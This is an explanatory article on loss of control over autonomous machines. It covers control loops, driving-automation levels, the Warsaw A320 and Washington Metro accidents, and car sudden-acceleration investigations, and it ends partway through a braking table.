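# Loss of control over autonomous systems: when a vehicle, machine or AI agent acts beyond its operators' intentions

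## What it means to control a machine that acts on its own

Loss of control over an autonomous system occurs when a machine that chooses its own actions does something its operator does not want, and the operator has no command that they know of and can give in time to change what it does. The operator is the person or organisation responsible for the machine while it runs, such as the driver of a car, the crew of an aircraft or the company behind a fleet of driverless taxis. Aviation, road safety, process engineering and, more recently, research on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little step-by-step instruction) each have their own terms for the problem, and these terms do not quite match.

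A car may speed up on a motorway without the driver intending it, for three different reasons. The driver may have pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, which is a human mistake, and the car responded as designed. Or the car may be on adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed but slows for the vehicle ahead. When the lorry in front turns off, the car returns to the 120 km/h that the driver set an hour earlier. This is an automation surprise, in which the machine follows its design but the operator does not expect the result, and a touch on the brake would end it. The driver has lost control only in the third case, in which the throttle sticks open and the brake, gear selector and ignition switch all have no effect.

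These may feel alike to the driver for the first few seconds, and one can turn into another. A working brake pedal is not much help if the driver needs eight seconds to work out why the car is accelerating and the bend is five seconds away.

### The control loop

A control loop is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting by which a controller keeps a process within limits. Cruise control is a simple example. The driver sets a speed of 100 km/h, and a sensor measures how fast the wheels turn. The controller, a piece of software, compares that reading with the set speed. Control engineers call the difference the error, which WPILib's *Controls Glossary*, part of the documentation of a code library for student robotics teams, defines as "reference minus an output or state". An actuator, here the motor that opens and closes the throttle, then changes the engine's power. The car's speed changes,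 the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

Now the car meets a hill. Suppose that it needs 20% throttle to hold 100 km/h on the flat and 40% on the slope, and that the simplest possible controller adds five points of throttle for every km/h of error:

throttle = 20 + 5 × error

The slope slows the car, and the error grows until the throttle reaches 40%, which happens when the car is 4 km/h too slow. There it stays. The car climbs at a steady 96 km/h and never gets back to 100, because closing the gap would take away the very throttle that keeps it climbing. Engineers usually cure this with a second term, which adds up the error over time:

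throttle = 20 + 5 × error + k × (sum of past errors)

Here k is a constant that sets how strongly past errors count. While the car is below 100, the sum grows and the throttle keeps opening until the speed is back at 100. At the top of the hill the road levels out and the car needs only 20% throttle again, but the sum still holds the 20 extra points it built up on the climb. The car therefore speeds up past 100 and stays above it until errors in the other direction have brought the sum back down. The driver feels the car accelerate with no foot on any pedal, even though every part of the control loop is working.

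A controller acts on its picture of the world, which engineers call a process model, and that picture can be wrong even when the hardware works. A simple cruise control's process model is one number, the measured speed, plus the assumption that the wheels turn as fast as the car travels. On ice, the driven wheels may spin faster than that, pushing the reading above the set speed. The controller then closes the throttle, and the car slows although it was never too fast. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that borrows from cybernetics and control theory, lists failures in other parts of the control cycle by function: sensing that is distorted, too coarse or too late; decisions that are rigid or never made; and actions at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

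The driver forms a second control loop around the first. They sense through their eyes and the speedometer, act through the foot and the buttons, and rely on a mental picture of which system is on, what speed it will hold, and what it will do when the lorry ahead turns off. In the motorway case, the cruise control sensed the road correctly, but the driver misunderstood the cruise control. An investigator who examines only the inner loop will find no fault and may conclude that nothing happened.

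### Automation, autonomy and the levels of driving

In automation, a machine follows preset rules to do a task that a person would otherwise do. An autonomous system chooses its own actions for some time without a command for each one. Cruise control is automated, while a driverless taxi is autonomous because it picks its lane, judges gaps in traffic and decides when to give way. The boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest. Banks, Shaw and Large, in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, base the distinction on authority. They call a system automated if the driver starts it and can switch it off at will, and autonomous if it acts without human intervention. They therefore count electronic stability control, which intervenes to stop a skid, as autonomous.

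SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in its J3016 standard. The current revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), excludes stability control and automatic emergency braking from driving automation because they intervene only for a moment and don't change the driver's role. SAE asks how long the machine acts alone, while the other camp asks whether anyone can overrule it, and an account of an accident needs to answer both questions.

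SAE's engineers also object to the word "autonomous", and SAE International's *J3016* (2018) gives two reasons. A vehicle that depends on outside data is better described as cooperative than as self-sufficient. And autonomy in law means self-government, which no car has, since automated driving systems run on algorithms "and otherwise obey the commands of users". The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, published jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, still lists the word as deprecated. The objection is fair as far as it goes, but roboticists and AI researchers use the word anyway, and a machine that runs for minutes or hours without a command for each act needs some name.

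SAE instead offers a scale of six levels, based on who does what while the feature is in use. The table shortens the 2026 wording. SAE cautions that these short descriptions are aids to understanding and that the formal definitions are elsewhere in the standard.

| Level | What the feature does | Who must watch the road | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving; at most warnings or a momentary intervention | The driver | Automatic emergency braking |
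| 1 | Steers or manages speed | The driver, continually | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and manages speed | The driver, continually | Lane centring combined with adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | Drives under defined conditions | The system, but the driver must take over after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction | A feature for slow motorway traffic |
| 4 | Drives under defined conditions and reaches a safe state without human help | The system | Waymo's driverless taxis |
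| 5 | Drives in all conditions in which a person could | The system | None in service |

For a driver, the most important change comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 and below, the rule from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, is "you drive, you monitor", however much of the steering the car does. At Level 3 the person may look away but must stay ready to drive, and at Level 4 the person is a passenger. Under the 2018 text, a person at Level 3 is expected to notice obvious trouble, such as a broken suspension part, even if the system gives no alert.

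*If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's taxis to explain the difference between Levels 4 and 5, the two highest levels of driving automation. A Level 4 system drives itself only within its operating limits, which are the places, conditions and actions for which it has approval. These limits can be very narrow. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on closed tracks have met the Level 4 description for decades. A Level 5 system would have only the limits of a competent human driver, so it would still pull over in a white-out.

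Three rules of the scale matter when reading an accident report. First, a level applies to the feature in use, not to the whole vehicle. One car may operate at Levels 1, 2 and 4 on a single trip, so the investigator must first establish which feature was running. Second, the manufacturer assigns the level based on what the feature is designed to do, not on test results. Third, people keep their assigned role even when they fail to perform it. A Level 1 driver who ignores the road is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the person who must take over.

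Because of these rules, the scale is a good guide to duty but a poor one to ability. Banks and colleagues cite a warning that drivers may have no control but all of the accountability. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how car buyers, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels, and found a mismatch between what the scale makes clear and what its audience understands or needs to know. They also concede that it is hard to propose a clearly better scale.

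### Knowing, changing and stopping in time

SAE's engineers also avoid the word "control" because lawyers, engineers and ordinary speakers mean different things by it. For example, the 2018 text notes that saying a driver "does not have control" may suggest that all human authority is gone, when the person has only let a machine do the steering. SAE advises anyone who must use the word to qualify it.

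For judging incidents, control means the operator's ability to know what the machine is doing, to change it, and to stop it before harm is done. Knowing corresponds to the sensing half of the operator's loop, and it takes more than watching the machine move. The motorway driver could see the speed rising but did not know that adaptive cruise control was on, with 120 km/h stored in its memory. Changing what the machine is doing takes a command that has the intended effect, so there must be a working path from the button to the wheels and the operator must know the button exists.

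Stopping a machine is a special case of changing what it does, but it is worth treating separately because the operator only needs to know that the machine should not continue, not what it should do instead. The stop must still leave the machine somewhere harmless. A car can stop at the roadside, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent, and a driverless taxi that obeys a stop command on a level crossing makes the situation more dangerous.

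Control also depends on time. A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres a second, so if an operator takes two seconds to understand a problem and one to act, the car travels 83 metres before it starts to brake. The same command may come soon enough on an empty straight road but too late in traffic. Whether the operator had control therefore depends on the situation as much as on the machine, and the definition of loss of control covers only commands that the operator has, knows of and can give in time.

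Chin and colleagues would find this too narrow. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they deliberately leave out any mention of control over a thing. Their example is a farmer who cannot cook and goes hungry after a great harvest. In this sense, people can lose control even if no machine gains it, and they can keep control without commanding the machine directly. This wide definition works better for a government or a school, which no one operates directly. It is too broad for investigating a single incident with a single machine, since a passenger who arrives late has also failed to reach a goal. Investigators still need to know the operator's goals, though, because otherwise they can't tell whether the machine departed from them.

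### Two older meanings of "loss of control"

In aviation, "loss of control in flight" means that an aircraft has left its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it flies normally, or has unintentionally strayed from its intended path. The most common textbook example is the stall. When a wing meets the air beyond a critical angle, the smooth airflow over it breaks away, lift drops, and the controls respond weakly or in unexpected ways. Ice, a broken part, a pilot who pulls the nose too high or an automatic system can cause a stall.

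In aviation, "loss of control" describes the aircraft's condition. It does not assign blame or imply that the pilots can no longer do anything useful. Pilots train to recover from stalls by lowering the nose, and with enough height they often can. Aviation has a separate category, controlled flight into terrain, for crews that steer a sound aircraft into a mountainside without realising where it is. Such a crew can have full control in the aviator's sense while lacking the knowledge that control in the wider sense requires.

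Systems safety, the branch of engineering that studies accidents in whole organisations and machines together, uses the phrase "loss of control" even more broadly. Its best-known version is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) summarises the model as saying that a system is safe as long as it stays within certain bounds, called safety constraints, and that some set of controllers has the job of keeping it there. Control is lost when the system crosses a bound, even if nothing has broken.

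A basic cruise control can fail to hold a car's speed on a long descent because it works the throttle but not the brakes. Even with the throttle fully closed, the car gathers speed and passes the limit, although the sensor, software and actuator are all working correctly. Cyberneticists say that such a controller lacks requisite variety, meaning that it has too few means of action for the disturbances it may meet. The driver and the cruise control together can still enforce the limit if the driver brakes, but not if the driver assumes that cruise control also handles descents. Leveson's analysis also covers the manual that never mentioned descents and the manufacturer who approved it, since both are part of the control structure.

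System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis, turns the model into a procedure. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. Next they draw the control structure, showing each controller and its commands. They then ask how each command could be unsafe, and finally work out what could cause this in the controller, the actuator, the sensor or the process itself. Barrett and colleagues recommend the procedure for systems that contain AI because older methods are designed to find broken components, while an AI system may do exactly what its training prepared it to do and still cause harm. Their own framework covers only the simple case of one controller and one process.

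Leveson's meaning takes in much more than the operator's inability to act. If a driver watches the speed climb to 140 km/h on the descent and does nothing, the safety constraint has failed and STAMP counts control as lost. By the narrower definition that driver had control and did not use it. The broad sense is the better one for redesigning a system, because it keeps the search going after the first careless person turns up. For deciding what happened in a given minute the narrow one is more use, since it separates the driver who could have stopped the car from the driver who could not. (Definitions written for AI tend to add a further condition, that nobody has a clear way of regaining control.)

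### Control by degrees

Even in the narrow sense, control is seldom simply present or absent. Chin and colleagues argue that it varies with who holds it and at what level. When cruise control fails on a steep climb, it no longer controls the speed, but the driver still controls the car. A passenger in a driverless taxi has chosen the destination but cannot steer. The company can withdraw the whole fleet from service but may be unable to turn one wheel by ten degrees in the next second. There is therefore no answer to whether "the humans" had control of that taxi, but there is one to whether the company could have halted it before the junction.

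How much a loss of control matters also depends on the level at which it happens. A failure at a low level need not affect the levels above it. If a lane-keeping feature drops out and the driver keeps steering, the journey continues. A higher level can also fail while a lower one works, as when a driver steers perfectly for an hour along a route that the navigation system has drawn to the wrong town.

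Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee (2021) the view, in the literature on AI, that people cannot lose control they never had. This is a useful check when applied to a particular machine. If the stop button was never connected to the motor, the operator had lacked control since the day of installation, and the accident was the first time anyone needed the button. The view is too broad as a general claim about machines, since brakes and switches do work.

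## Establishing what the operators intended

Calling an event a loss of control means claiming that the machine did something its operator did not want. Recorders and wreckage usually show what the machine did, but the operator's intention is harder to establish because it has three layers. The first is the command, which is the instruction the operator actually gave, such as a button press, a lever position or a set speed. The second is the operating limits, which apply to aircraft and trains as well as driverless taxis. The third is the purpose, which is the result the operator hoped the command would produce.

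In the motorway example, the driver's command was to hold 120 km/h. The owner's manual sets the operating limits, and may warn against using cruise control on winding or slippery roads. The driver's purpose was to travel at a steady speed without hitting anything. Suppose the lorry turns off just before a tight bend and the car speeds up again. The car is still following the command, and on a dry road it may also be within its operating limits, but it no longer serves the driver's purpose. A driver who complains that the car "ignored" them is right only in that sense, because the car did follow the command.

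Commands, limits and purposes each leave different evidence. Commands are the easiest to recover because data recorders store switch and lever positions with times. Limits are in manuals, certificates and company rules, which may contradict each other. Investigators have to look for purposes in design papers, training material and what people said at the time, although some, such as not running into the train in front, are obvious without documents.

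Evidence of what the operators intended should date from before the harm. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report to NASA on cockpit automation, describe reviewers who know how an accident ended and ask how the crew could have missed the critical piece of information. The same hindsight can distort an account of intentions. After an aircraft runs off a runway, for example, a reviewer might write that the crew aimed to stop in the shortest possible distance, even though they spoke only about the wind in the cockpit.

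### How a machine departs from an intention

Sometimes control is lost because a part breaks. When a throttle jams open, for example, the recorder shows the driver's foot off the accelerator while the engine still delivers power. This mismatch between command and response is a sign of a broken part, and a damaged component or a bench test that reproduces the fault should support it.

A controller can respond correctly to a false estimate of its situation, as when cruise control calculates a car's speed from wheels spinning on ice. The log then looks normal on its own, and investigators can find the error only by comparing the log with independent evidence, such as a satellite position, tyre marks or the wreckage.

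A machine can also follow every rule but fail to serve their purpose. Its readings are accurate and its software applies the rules correctly, yet harm follows. This is the hardest departure to recognise because a search for faults finds none. It differs from a case in which the machine correctly carries out a wrong instruction, for instance because the operator entered 120 instead of 100 or selected the wrong mode. A wrong instruction appears in the command log as an entry that disagrees with what the operator said or did around the same time.

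Finally, the situation may be one the engineers did not design the system for. The sign is a measured condition beyond a written limit, or a condition that no document mentions. Unless the designers built in a check, the machine can keep operating beyond a written limit, and the operator must remember the limit and notice when conditions exceed it, often while busy with something else.

One event can show several of these departures, as a landing at Warsaw did.

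### Warsaw, 1993: waiting for proof of the ground

Lufthansa flight 2904 landed at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 as a storm front crossed the airport. The Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway, hit an embankment and caught fire. One of the two pilots and one of the 64 passengers died. Poland's Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw reconstructed the landing second by second in its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

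The crew had heard that earlier arrivals met wind shear, an abrupt change of wind along the flight path. Lufthansa's manual allowed them to add up to 20 knots to the approach speed as a reserve against it, and they did. The tower reported a light wind from ahead and to the right. But the front was turning the wind round, and the aircraft touched down with 18 knots of wind behind it, against an approved maximum of 10. At a height of 50 feet it was flying at 159 knots through the air and, with the wind pushing, 172 knots (about 320 km/h) over the ground. The normal airspeed for its weight was 130 knots. (The Commission gives the excess as 20 knots in one passage and 30 in another; subtraction gives 29.)

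An A320 has three means of slowing down on a runway. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wing and destroy its lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on the wheels. Reversers redirect engine thrust forwards. Wheel brakes do the rest. Because spoilers or reverse thrust at the wrong moment in flight could bring the aircraft down, the designers made the computers check for evidence of the ground first. The conditions were:

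- Spoilers: the shock-absorbing struts of both main landing gears have compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or the wheels on both sides turn faster than 72 knots.
- Reversers: both struts have compressed.
- Wheel brakes: the wheels on both sides turn faster than 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates.

The right main wheels touched down at 15:33:48, 770 metres past the start of the runway. The pilot had banked about 3 degrees to the right against the crosswind, so the left side carried too little weight to compress its strut. The nose wheel came down three seconds later, and a second after that the crew set the reverser levers to full, but the reversers stayed shut. The pilot pressed the brake pedals, got no braking, and asked his colleague for help. The left strut did not compress until 15:33:57, when the aircraft was 1,525 metres past the start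 of the runway.

The delay lasted nine seconds and used up 755 metres of the 2,800-metre runway. The spoilers then rose fully within two seconds, the wheel brakes began working after about four, and the reversers reached full effect after five. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

The aircraft was on the ground, but none of the conditions for detecting this had been met. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, explains why by calculating the loads. At 149 knots, the speed when the nose wheel touched, the wings still carried 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight, which left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both struts takes 12.6 tonnes, 6.3 on each. Level wings would therefore not have solved the problem, and Leyman, an engineer with past connections to Airbus, estimates that the delay would still have been about four seconds. The wheel-speed conditions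 were not met either, because the tyres were aquaplaning, sliding on a film of water without spinning up.

No part broke at Warsaw, and the sensors correctly showed that the left strut had not compressed. The error was in the designers' rules, which treated an uncompressed strut as meaning that the aircraft was not on the ground. The logic worked as designed but did not serve the purpose of stopping on the runway, in a landing with a tailwind beyond the approved limit.

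The crew had no command that could override the lock on the spoilers and reversers. They could switch the wheel brakes to an alternate mode without the wheel-speed condition, but this could not have restored the grip lost to the water. They could also have taken off again, which the Main Commission judged both justified and still feasible. For several seconds, then, they had lost control of the spoilers and reversers but not of the aircraft.

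How much the nine-second delay mattered is less clear than its length suggests. Leyman modelled the landing under different conditions, partly guessing the aerodynamic values. Without the delay, and with nothing else changed, the aircraft stops 2,745 metres from the start of the runway. That is 85 metres before the end if the runway is 2,830 metres long, as he assumes, or 55 metres by the Commission's runway length. He also gives a stopping point of 2,510 metres, but that figure assumes no aquaplaning either. Reducing the excess airspeed to Lufthansa's limit of 20 knots, with nothing else changed, gives 2,700 metres. With both the airspeed and the tailwind at their limits, and the wings level, the struts compress at once and the aircraft stops in 2,225 metres.

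The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and added that the braking design and gaps in the manual had affected their actions. The manual allowed the extra 20 knots but gave no method for calculating the extra runway needed. Leyman thought it unhelpful to single out one cause, since changing any one of several factors would have prevented the accident.

### Washington, 2009: a train that did not register

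The Washington Metro collision of 22 June 2009 began with a false reading from the train detection system. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the official investigation by the US transport safety board, explains how that system worked. The line was divided into short blocks of track, and a transmitter at one end of each block sent an audio-frequency signal through the rails to a receiver at the other. If the signal arrived, it held up a relay (an electrically operated switch), and the system treated the block as vacant. When a train entered the block, its wheels and axles short-circuited the rails, so the signal no longer reached the receiver, the relay dropped, and the system treated the block as occupied.

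This design is cautious because a dead transmitter or a cut cable also drops the relay. Most faults therefore cause needless stops by indicating a train that isn't there, but a fault that resembles the signal is dangerous.

Such a fault appeared five days before the accident, when a maintenance crew replaced a part that connects the transmitter to the rails in block B2-304. To get the relay to pick up, they had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. At that setting its amplifier produced stray pulses that leaked through the metal equipment racks into the receiver and resembled the real signal closely enough to hold the relay up. For the next five days the block missed almost every train that entered it.

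Another precaution at first prevented anything worse. The system sent speed commands only into occupied blocks, and a train that received none defaulted to a limit of 0 mph. Trains began to slow in B2-304, coasted into the next block, where the system detected them, and picked up speed again. On 22 June, however, train 214 entered B2-304 at about 25 mph, well below the 45 mph the system allowed, because another train was close ahead. It stopped with its whole length inside the 225-metre block.

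Train 112 was following another train in automatic mode. At 4:56:41 p.m. the system cut its speed command from 55 mph to 0, and by the NTSB's calculation the train stopped at about 4:57:03. At 4:57:20 the command went back to 55 mph. Train 112 accelerated towards the stationary train ahead, which the system no longer detected, and hit it within about 50 seconds at about 49 mph. Nine people died, including the operator of train 112.

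The emergency brake worked, and investigators found its button pressed. In a reconstruction, the whole rear of the stopped train was visible only within 470 feet (143 metres). An operator who braked at that distance would still have hit it at about 24 mph, and one who took three seconds longer at about 44 mph. Part of the train was visible from 1,180 feet, but the operator still had to realise that it was not moving and that her own train would not slow for it. The NTSB concluded that she did not have enough time to prevent the crash, so control was lost even though the brake worked. In 2005, when a block near Rosslyn station had failed in the same way, two train operators saw the train ahead early enough to stop, by their own estimates, about 50 and 20 feet short of it.

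After the crash, the relay for B2-304 was still up, indicating a vacant block, although two wrecked trains were in it. This false indication had been detectable for five days, but staff at the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs the Metro, had become used to such signs. The control centre's software produced about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week and cleared them without requiring anyone to respond. Train operators reported nothing either. The NTSB linked this to the speed reductions that normally keep trains apart, according to IEEE Spectrum's *US Safety Board Determines DC Metro Crash Was Failure*. The operator of train 214 took the 0 mph reading for an ordinary response to the train ahead.

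After the near-collisions at Rosslyn, WMATA told technicians to test whether each track circuit detected a simulated train in the middle of its block as well as at the transmitter end. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew of this procedure. On 17 June a team tested B2-304 only at the transmitter end, where detection still worked, and concluded that the circuit was safe. The leader of the installation crew said that her team had successfully tested three points that morning, but the data were too erratic to confirm this. The NTSB named two probable causes, the failure of the track-circuit equipment and WMATA's failure to ensure that technicians routinely used the fuller test.

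The new component met its specification, 55% power was well within the design range, and the manufacturer knew of continuous stray oscillation in its equipment and considered it harmless, though it would still be reasonable to say that a part broke. The rest of the system then acted correctly on false information. The software that set the speeds did not take earlier train positions into account, so a train could disappear from a block without entering the next one, and the program would not treat this as a contradiction.

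### "Performed as designed"

Woods and Sarter list "performed as designed" among the replies that designers give when shown a breakdown between people and automation. The reply is correct if, for example, a driver says that the car sped up by itself and the log shows a stored speed of 120 km/h and an open lane. Nobody then needs to look for a broken throttle. The reply is also a reasonable defence if the operator knowingly exceeded the machine's working limits. Leyman's figure of 2,225 metres gives the A320's designers only a partial defence of this kind, because the crew don't appear to have grasped how strong the tailwind was.

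If the complaint is about the design itself, saying that a machine "worked as designed" only repeats it. At Warsaw, the spoilers stayed down because the design rules kept them down, and people objected to those rules. In Washington, 55 mph was the proper command for a train with vacant track ahead. Stating what the machine was designed to do helps identify which complaint is being made. The Warsaw aircraft followed its rule of keeping the spoilers shut until both struts compressed, but it did not fulfil the purpose of stopping on the runway.

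Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote about this gap in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", a 1960 essay in *Science*. He warned that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once they have started it, because its action is too fast or cannot be undone, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples is a machine that learns to play war as a game. If the rules for winning differ from what a country actually wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

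Wiener's warning applies when people cannot effectively interfere with the machine. A badly stated purpose is tolerable in a cruise control because the driver can brake, but it was dangerous at Warsaw because the crew could not override the logic. Designers can therefore either state the purpose better or preserve the operators' ability to interfere. The Main Commission proposed the second, asking Airbus to study an emergency release for the spoilers and reversers. Leyman points to a version of the first on the larger A330 and A340, where the braking sequence starts once the nose wheel and one main landing gear are on the ground. At Warsaw that rule would have released the spoilers at 15:33:51, six seconds and roughly 500 metres earlier.

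Both changes make it a little easier for spoilers to open in flight, because they accept weaker evidence that the aircraft is on the ground or bypass that evidence. The A320's designers were guarding against a real danger, so a fair criticism of their logic has to show that it balanced this danger badly against the danger of spoilers failing to open on landing. The A330 rule is good evidence that it did, because it still requires two separate signs that the aircraft is on the ground.

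Wiener's advice would not have helped in Washington, because the machine was designed to keep trains apart, as everyone wanted, but acted on false information. Consultants had once drawn up a fault tree for WMATA, a diagram of the ways trains might collide, but they left out failures inside the train control system.

Woods and Sarter object more broadly that describing machines as performing as designed keeps people thinking of two separate boxes, one electronic and one human, one of which must have failed. They quote a joking definition of "interface" as an arbitrary line drawn to share out the blame. They would instead examine how well the crew and the automation work together. This approach fits Warsaw, where the pilots believed they were down when one wheel touched the runway, but the computers' conditions for detecting a landing had not yet been met. It fits the last minute in Washington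 less well, since better cooperation would not have given the operator of train 112 another 100 metres.

### Whose intention counts

Manufacturers, operators and passengers may want different things from the same machine. Whether control was lost depends on the operator's intention, because the operator commands the machine. The manufacturer's intention is evidence of what the machine could be expected to do, and it matters when deciding who should fix the design. One reply Woods and Sarter collected from designers was "We only provided what the customer asked for!" This may be true and may shift some of the responsibility, but it doesn't change whether the crew could stop the aircraft.

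The manufacturer and the operator disagreed about the operating limits at Warsaw. Lufthansa allowed an extra 20 knots in wind shear, to be held until the flare just before touchdown. Airbus's manual allowed 15, and the company warned against carrying the excess speed down to the runway. By Leyman's calculation, the braking logic worked up to 23 knots above the normal speed, a margin of eight knots over Airbus's limit and three over Lufthansa's, which he thought too little in gusty weather. An investigator who finds two limits should measure the event against both, as Leyman did, because the margin may be adequate under one company's rules and almost zero under the other's.

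The organisation that runs a vehicle and the person driving it can also have different intentions. WMATA required its trains to run in automatic mode, but the driver of train 214 was operating it manually. He preferred to stop at the marker for eight-car trains, so that his whole train would be inside the station before the doors opened. He believed that his final responsibility for the passengers entitled him to do so. The NTSB disagreed, saying that such exceptions are for unusual circumstances in which following a rule would create a danger. The organisation's intention determines the operating limits. But an investigator judging whether the train obeyed its commands has to use the ones the driver gave, and it obeyed those. The faulty circuit failed to detect trains in either mode, though his low speed explains why this train stopped inside it. After the accident WMATA put all its trains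 into manual operation and made the eight-car marker the standard stopping place.

Passengers choose a destination but not how the machine gets there, so their wishes can't define its limits. The operator's wishes alone can't define them either when other people are at risk. A passenger in a hurry may be content for a driverless taxi to pass a stopped school bus, but the company has to intend for the taxi to obey the law that protects the children.

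## Finding out whether the machine or the person acted: sudden acceleration in cars

The investigators at Warsaw and Washington had recordings to work from, but there were usually none when an American car shot forward out of a parking space in the 1980s. The evidence was a driver who was certain of having pressed the brake, a damaged wall, and a car that ran perfectly when a mechanic tried it the next day. Either the driver had pressed the wrong pedal by mistake, or the car had an intermittent fault and the driver may really have lost control. Engineers still disagree about some of these cases.

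### The Audi 5000 and the 1989 study

NHTSA received complaints of sudden acceleration about almost every make of car, but the Audi 5000, a large German saloon, had an unusually high rate of them. The CBS programme *60 Minutes* covered the car on national television in November 1986, and the agency's administrator ordered an independent review the following year. The review, *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration* (Pollard and Sussman, 1989), studied ten models with advice from a panel that included an MIT engine specialist and a garage mechanic. It used the term "sudden acceleration" only for high-power acceleration from a standstill or a very low speed, with brakes that seemed not to work. In the typical complaint, the driver had just shifted an automatic gearbox out of Park.

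Investigators of sudden acceleration reasoned by elimination. An engine can't deliver high power without a lot of air, so the throttle must have been open. In cars of the time, only a stuck throttle or linkage, the cruise control or the driver's foot could hold it open. A stuck linkage leaves evidence, such as a frayed cable or a broken spring, that a mechanic can see and feel.

The cruise control was harder to rule out, because an intermittent electronic fault may leave no trace. But most units would not engage below 25 to 35 mph, many received no power in reverse, and pressing the brake switched them off. In nearly all recent designs, two independent parts would have had to fail at the same moment to open the throttle, then work normally when a mechanic checked them. One early-1980s Audi unit could open the throttle after a single fault, though nobody had documented a case. The researchers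 also ran Audi's controllers for months in a test chamber, varying the temperature from 0 to 150°F (−18 to 66°C) and adding radio interference. They never saw a throttle opening that a driver would have noticed.

NHTSA's test centre then simulated the worst cruise control fault, let each car accelerate for two seconds, and applied the brakes. The two Audis each travelled less than 19 feet (6 metres) before stopping, and the most powerful car, a Chevrolet Camaro, travelled up to 79 feet (24 metres). Pollard and Sussman concluded that if a car with sound brakes had gone much farther than that, either the driver had not braked properly or the cruise control was not to blame.

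Investigators found one relevant electronic fault in some Audi 5000s. The idle stabiliser, which keeps the engine turning while the car stands still, could push the car forward at up to 0.3 g for up to two seconds. At those limits a car reaches about 21 km/h and covers nearly six metres, enough to hit the back of a garage. The surge was far weaker than full power, but two experiments had shown that such a surge could startle some drivers into pressing the wrong pedal. The driver would then be continuing an acceleration that the car had started.

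A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake feels the car surge, presses harder to stop it, and makes it surge more. The driver cannot correct the error until they suspect their foot is on the wrong pedal. All the high-complaint cars whose pedals researchers measured had features that make this error easier, such as pedals that are close together or feel alike, but some cars with the same features had few complaints. In *Pedal Errors in Late-Model Automobiles*, Tomerlin and Vernoy (1990) counted 26 pedal errors in tests with stationary cars, 14 of them typical of unintended acceleration, but only one more in field tests.

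Pollard and Sussman therefore concluded that pedal error was the most probable explanation for the vast majority of incidents without an evident malfunction. They also reported that cars retrofitted with a shift-lock, which keeps the lever in Park until the driver presses the brake, drew fewer complaints. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because a driver already pressing the brake would also hold the car still if the engine surged on its own.

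Some engineers have never accepted the conclusion that drivers pressed the wrong pedal. Belt (2025), in *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause*, argues that it is wrong, starting with how the agency tested the brakes. A more general weakness is that an argument by elimination works only if it considers every possible cause. Pollard and Sussman could rule out engine computers because those computers did not move the throttle on any car at the time, but soon some did.

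### Toyota's floor mats and the power of the brakes

In electronic throttle control, sensors measure the accelerator pedal's position, a computer reads them, and a motor opens the throttle. No cable connects the pedal to the engine. Toyota had moved to this system by the time complaints about its cars became a national issue. HuffPost reported that the company issued one recall in late 2009 because floor mats could trap the accelerator, and another in early 2010 because some pedals could stick. Together the two recalls covered more than seven million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011).

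A trapped pedal is a mechanical fault, and the driver's account of it is accurate: the car accelerates with no foot on the accelerator. Whether the driver has lost control depends on the brakes. Take a 1,600 kg car at 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres per second. Suppose that a firm press on the brake slows it by 8 m/s² and that the engine at full throttle pushes it forward at 3 m/s². The stopping distance, leaving out the driver's reaction time, is

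distance = speed² ÷ (2 × net deceleration)

With the throttle closed, the car stops in 1,111 ÷ 16, or 69 metres. With the throttle fully open, the net deceleration is 5 m/s² and the car still stops, but it takes 111 metres.

The example assumes a high engine force, which takes about 160 kW at the wheels at that speed. With the accelerator floored, the cars in the 1989 study took between 3.3 and 5.3 seconds to reach 30 mph from a standstill, an average acceleration of 2.5 to 4.1 m/s², and engines push less hard at motorway speed. The tests also support the direction of the result, since every car needed a longer minimum distance to stop with its throttle wide open. Three of the cars required more pedal force than weaker drivers could apply.

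Pumping the brakes while the throttle is wide open makes a car much harder to stop. Most petrol cars have a brake booster that uses the partial vacuum in the engine's intake to multiply the force of the driver's foot. A wide-open throttle leaves almost no vacuum there, so the booster has only its reserve, and each release and new press uses up some of that reserve.

| Throttle and brake assistance | Braking | Engine's push | Distance from 120 km/h |
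|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, full assistance | 8 m/s² | none | 69 m |
| Open, full assistance | 8 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 111 m |
| Open, assistance partly gone | 5 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 278 m |
| Open, no assistance | 2 m/s² | 3 m/s² | The car does not stop |

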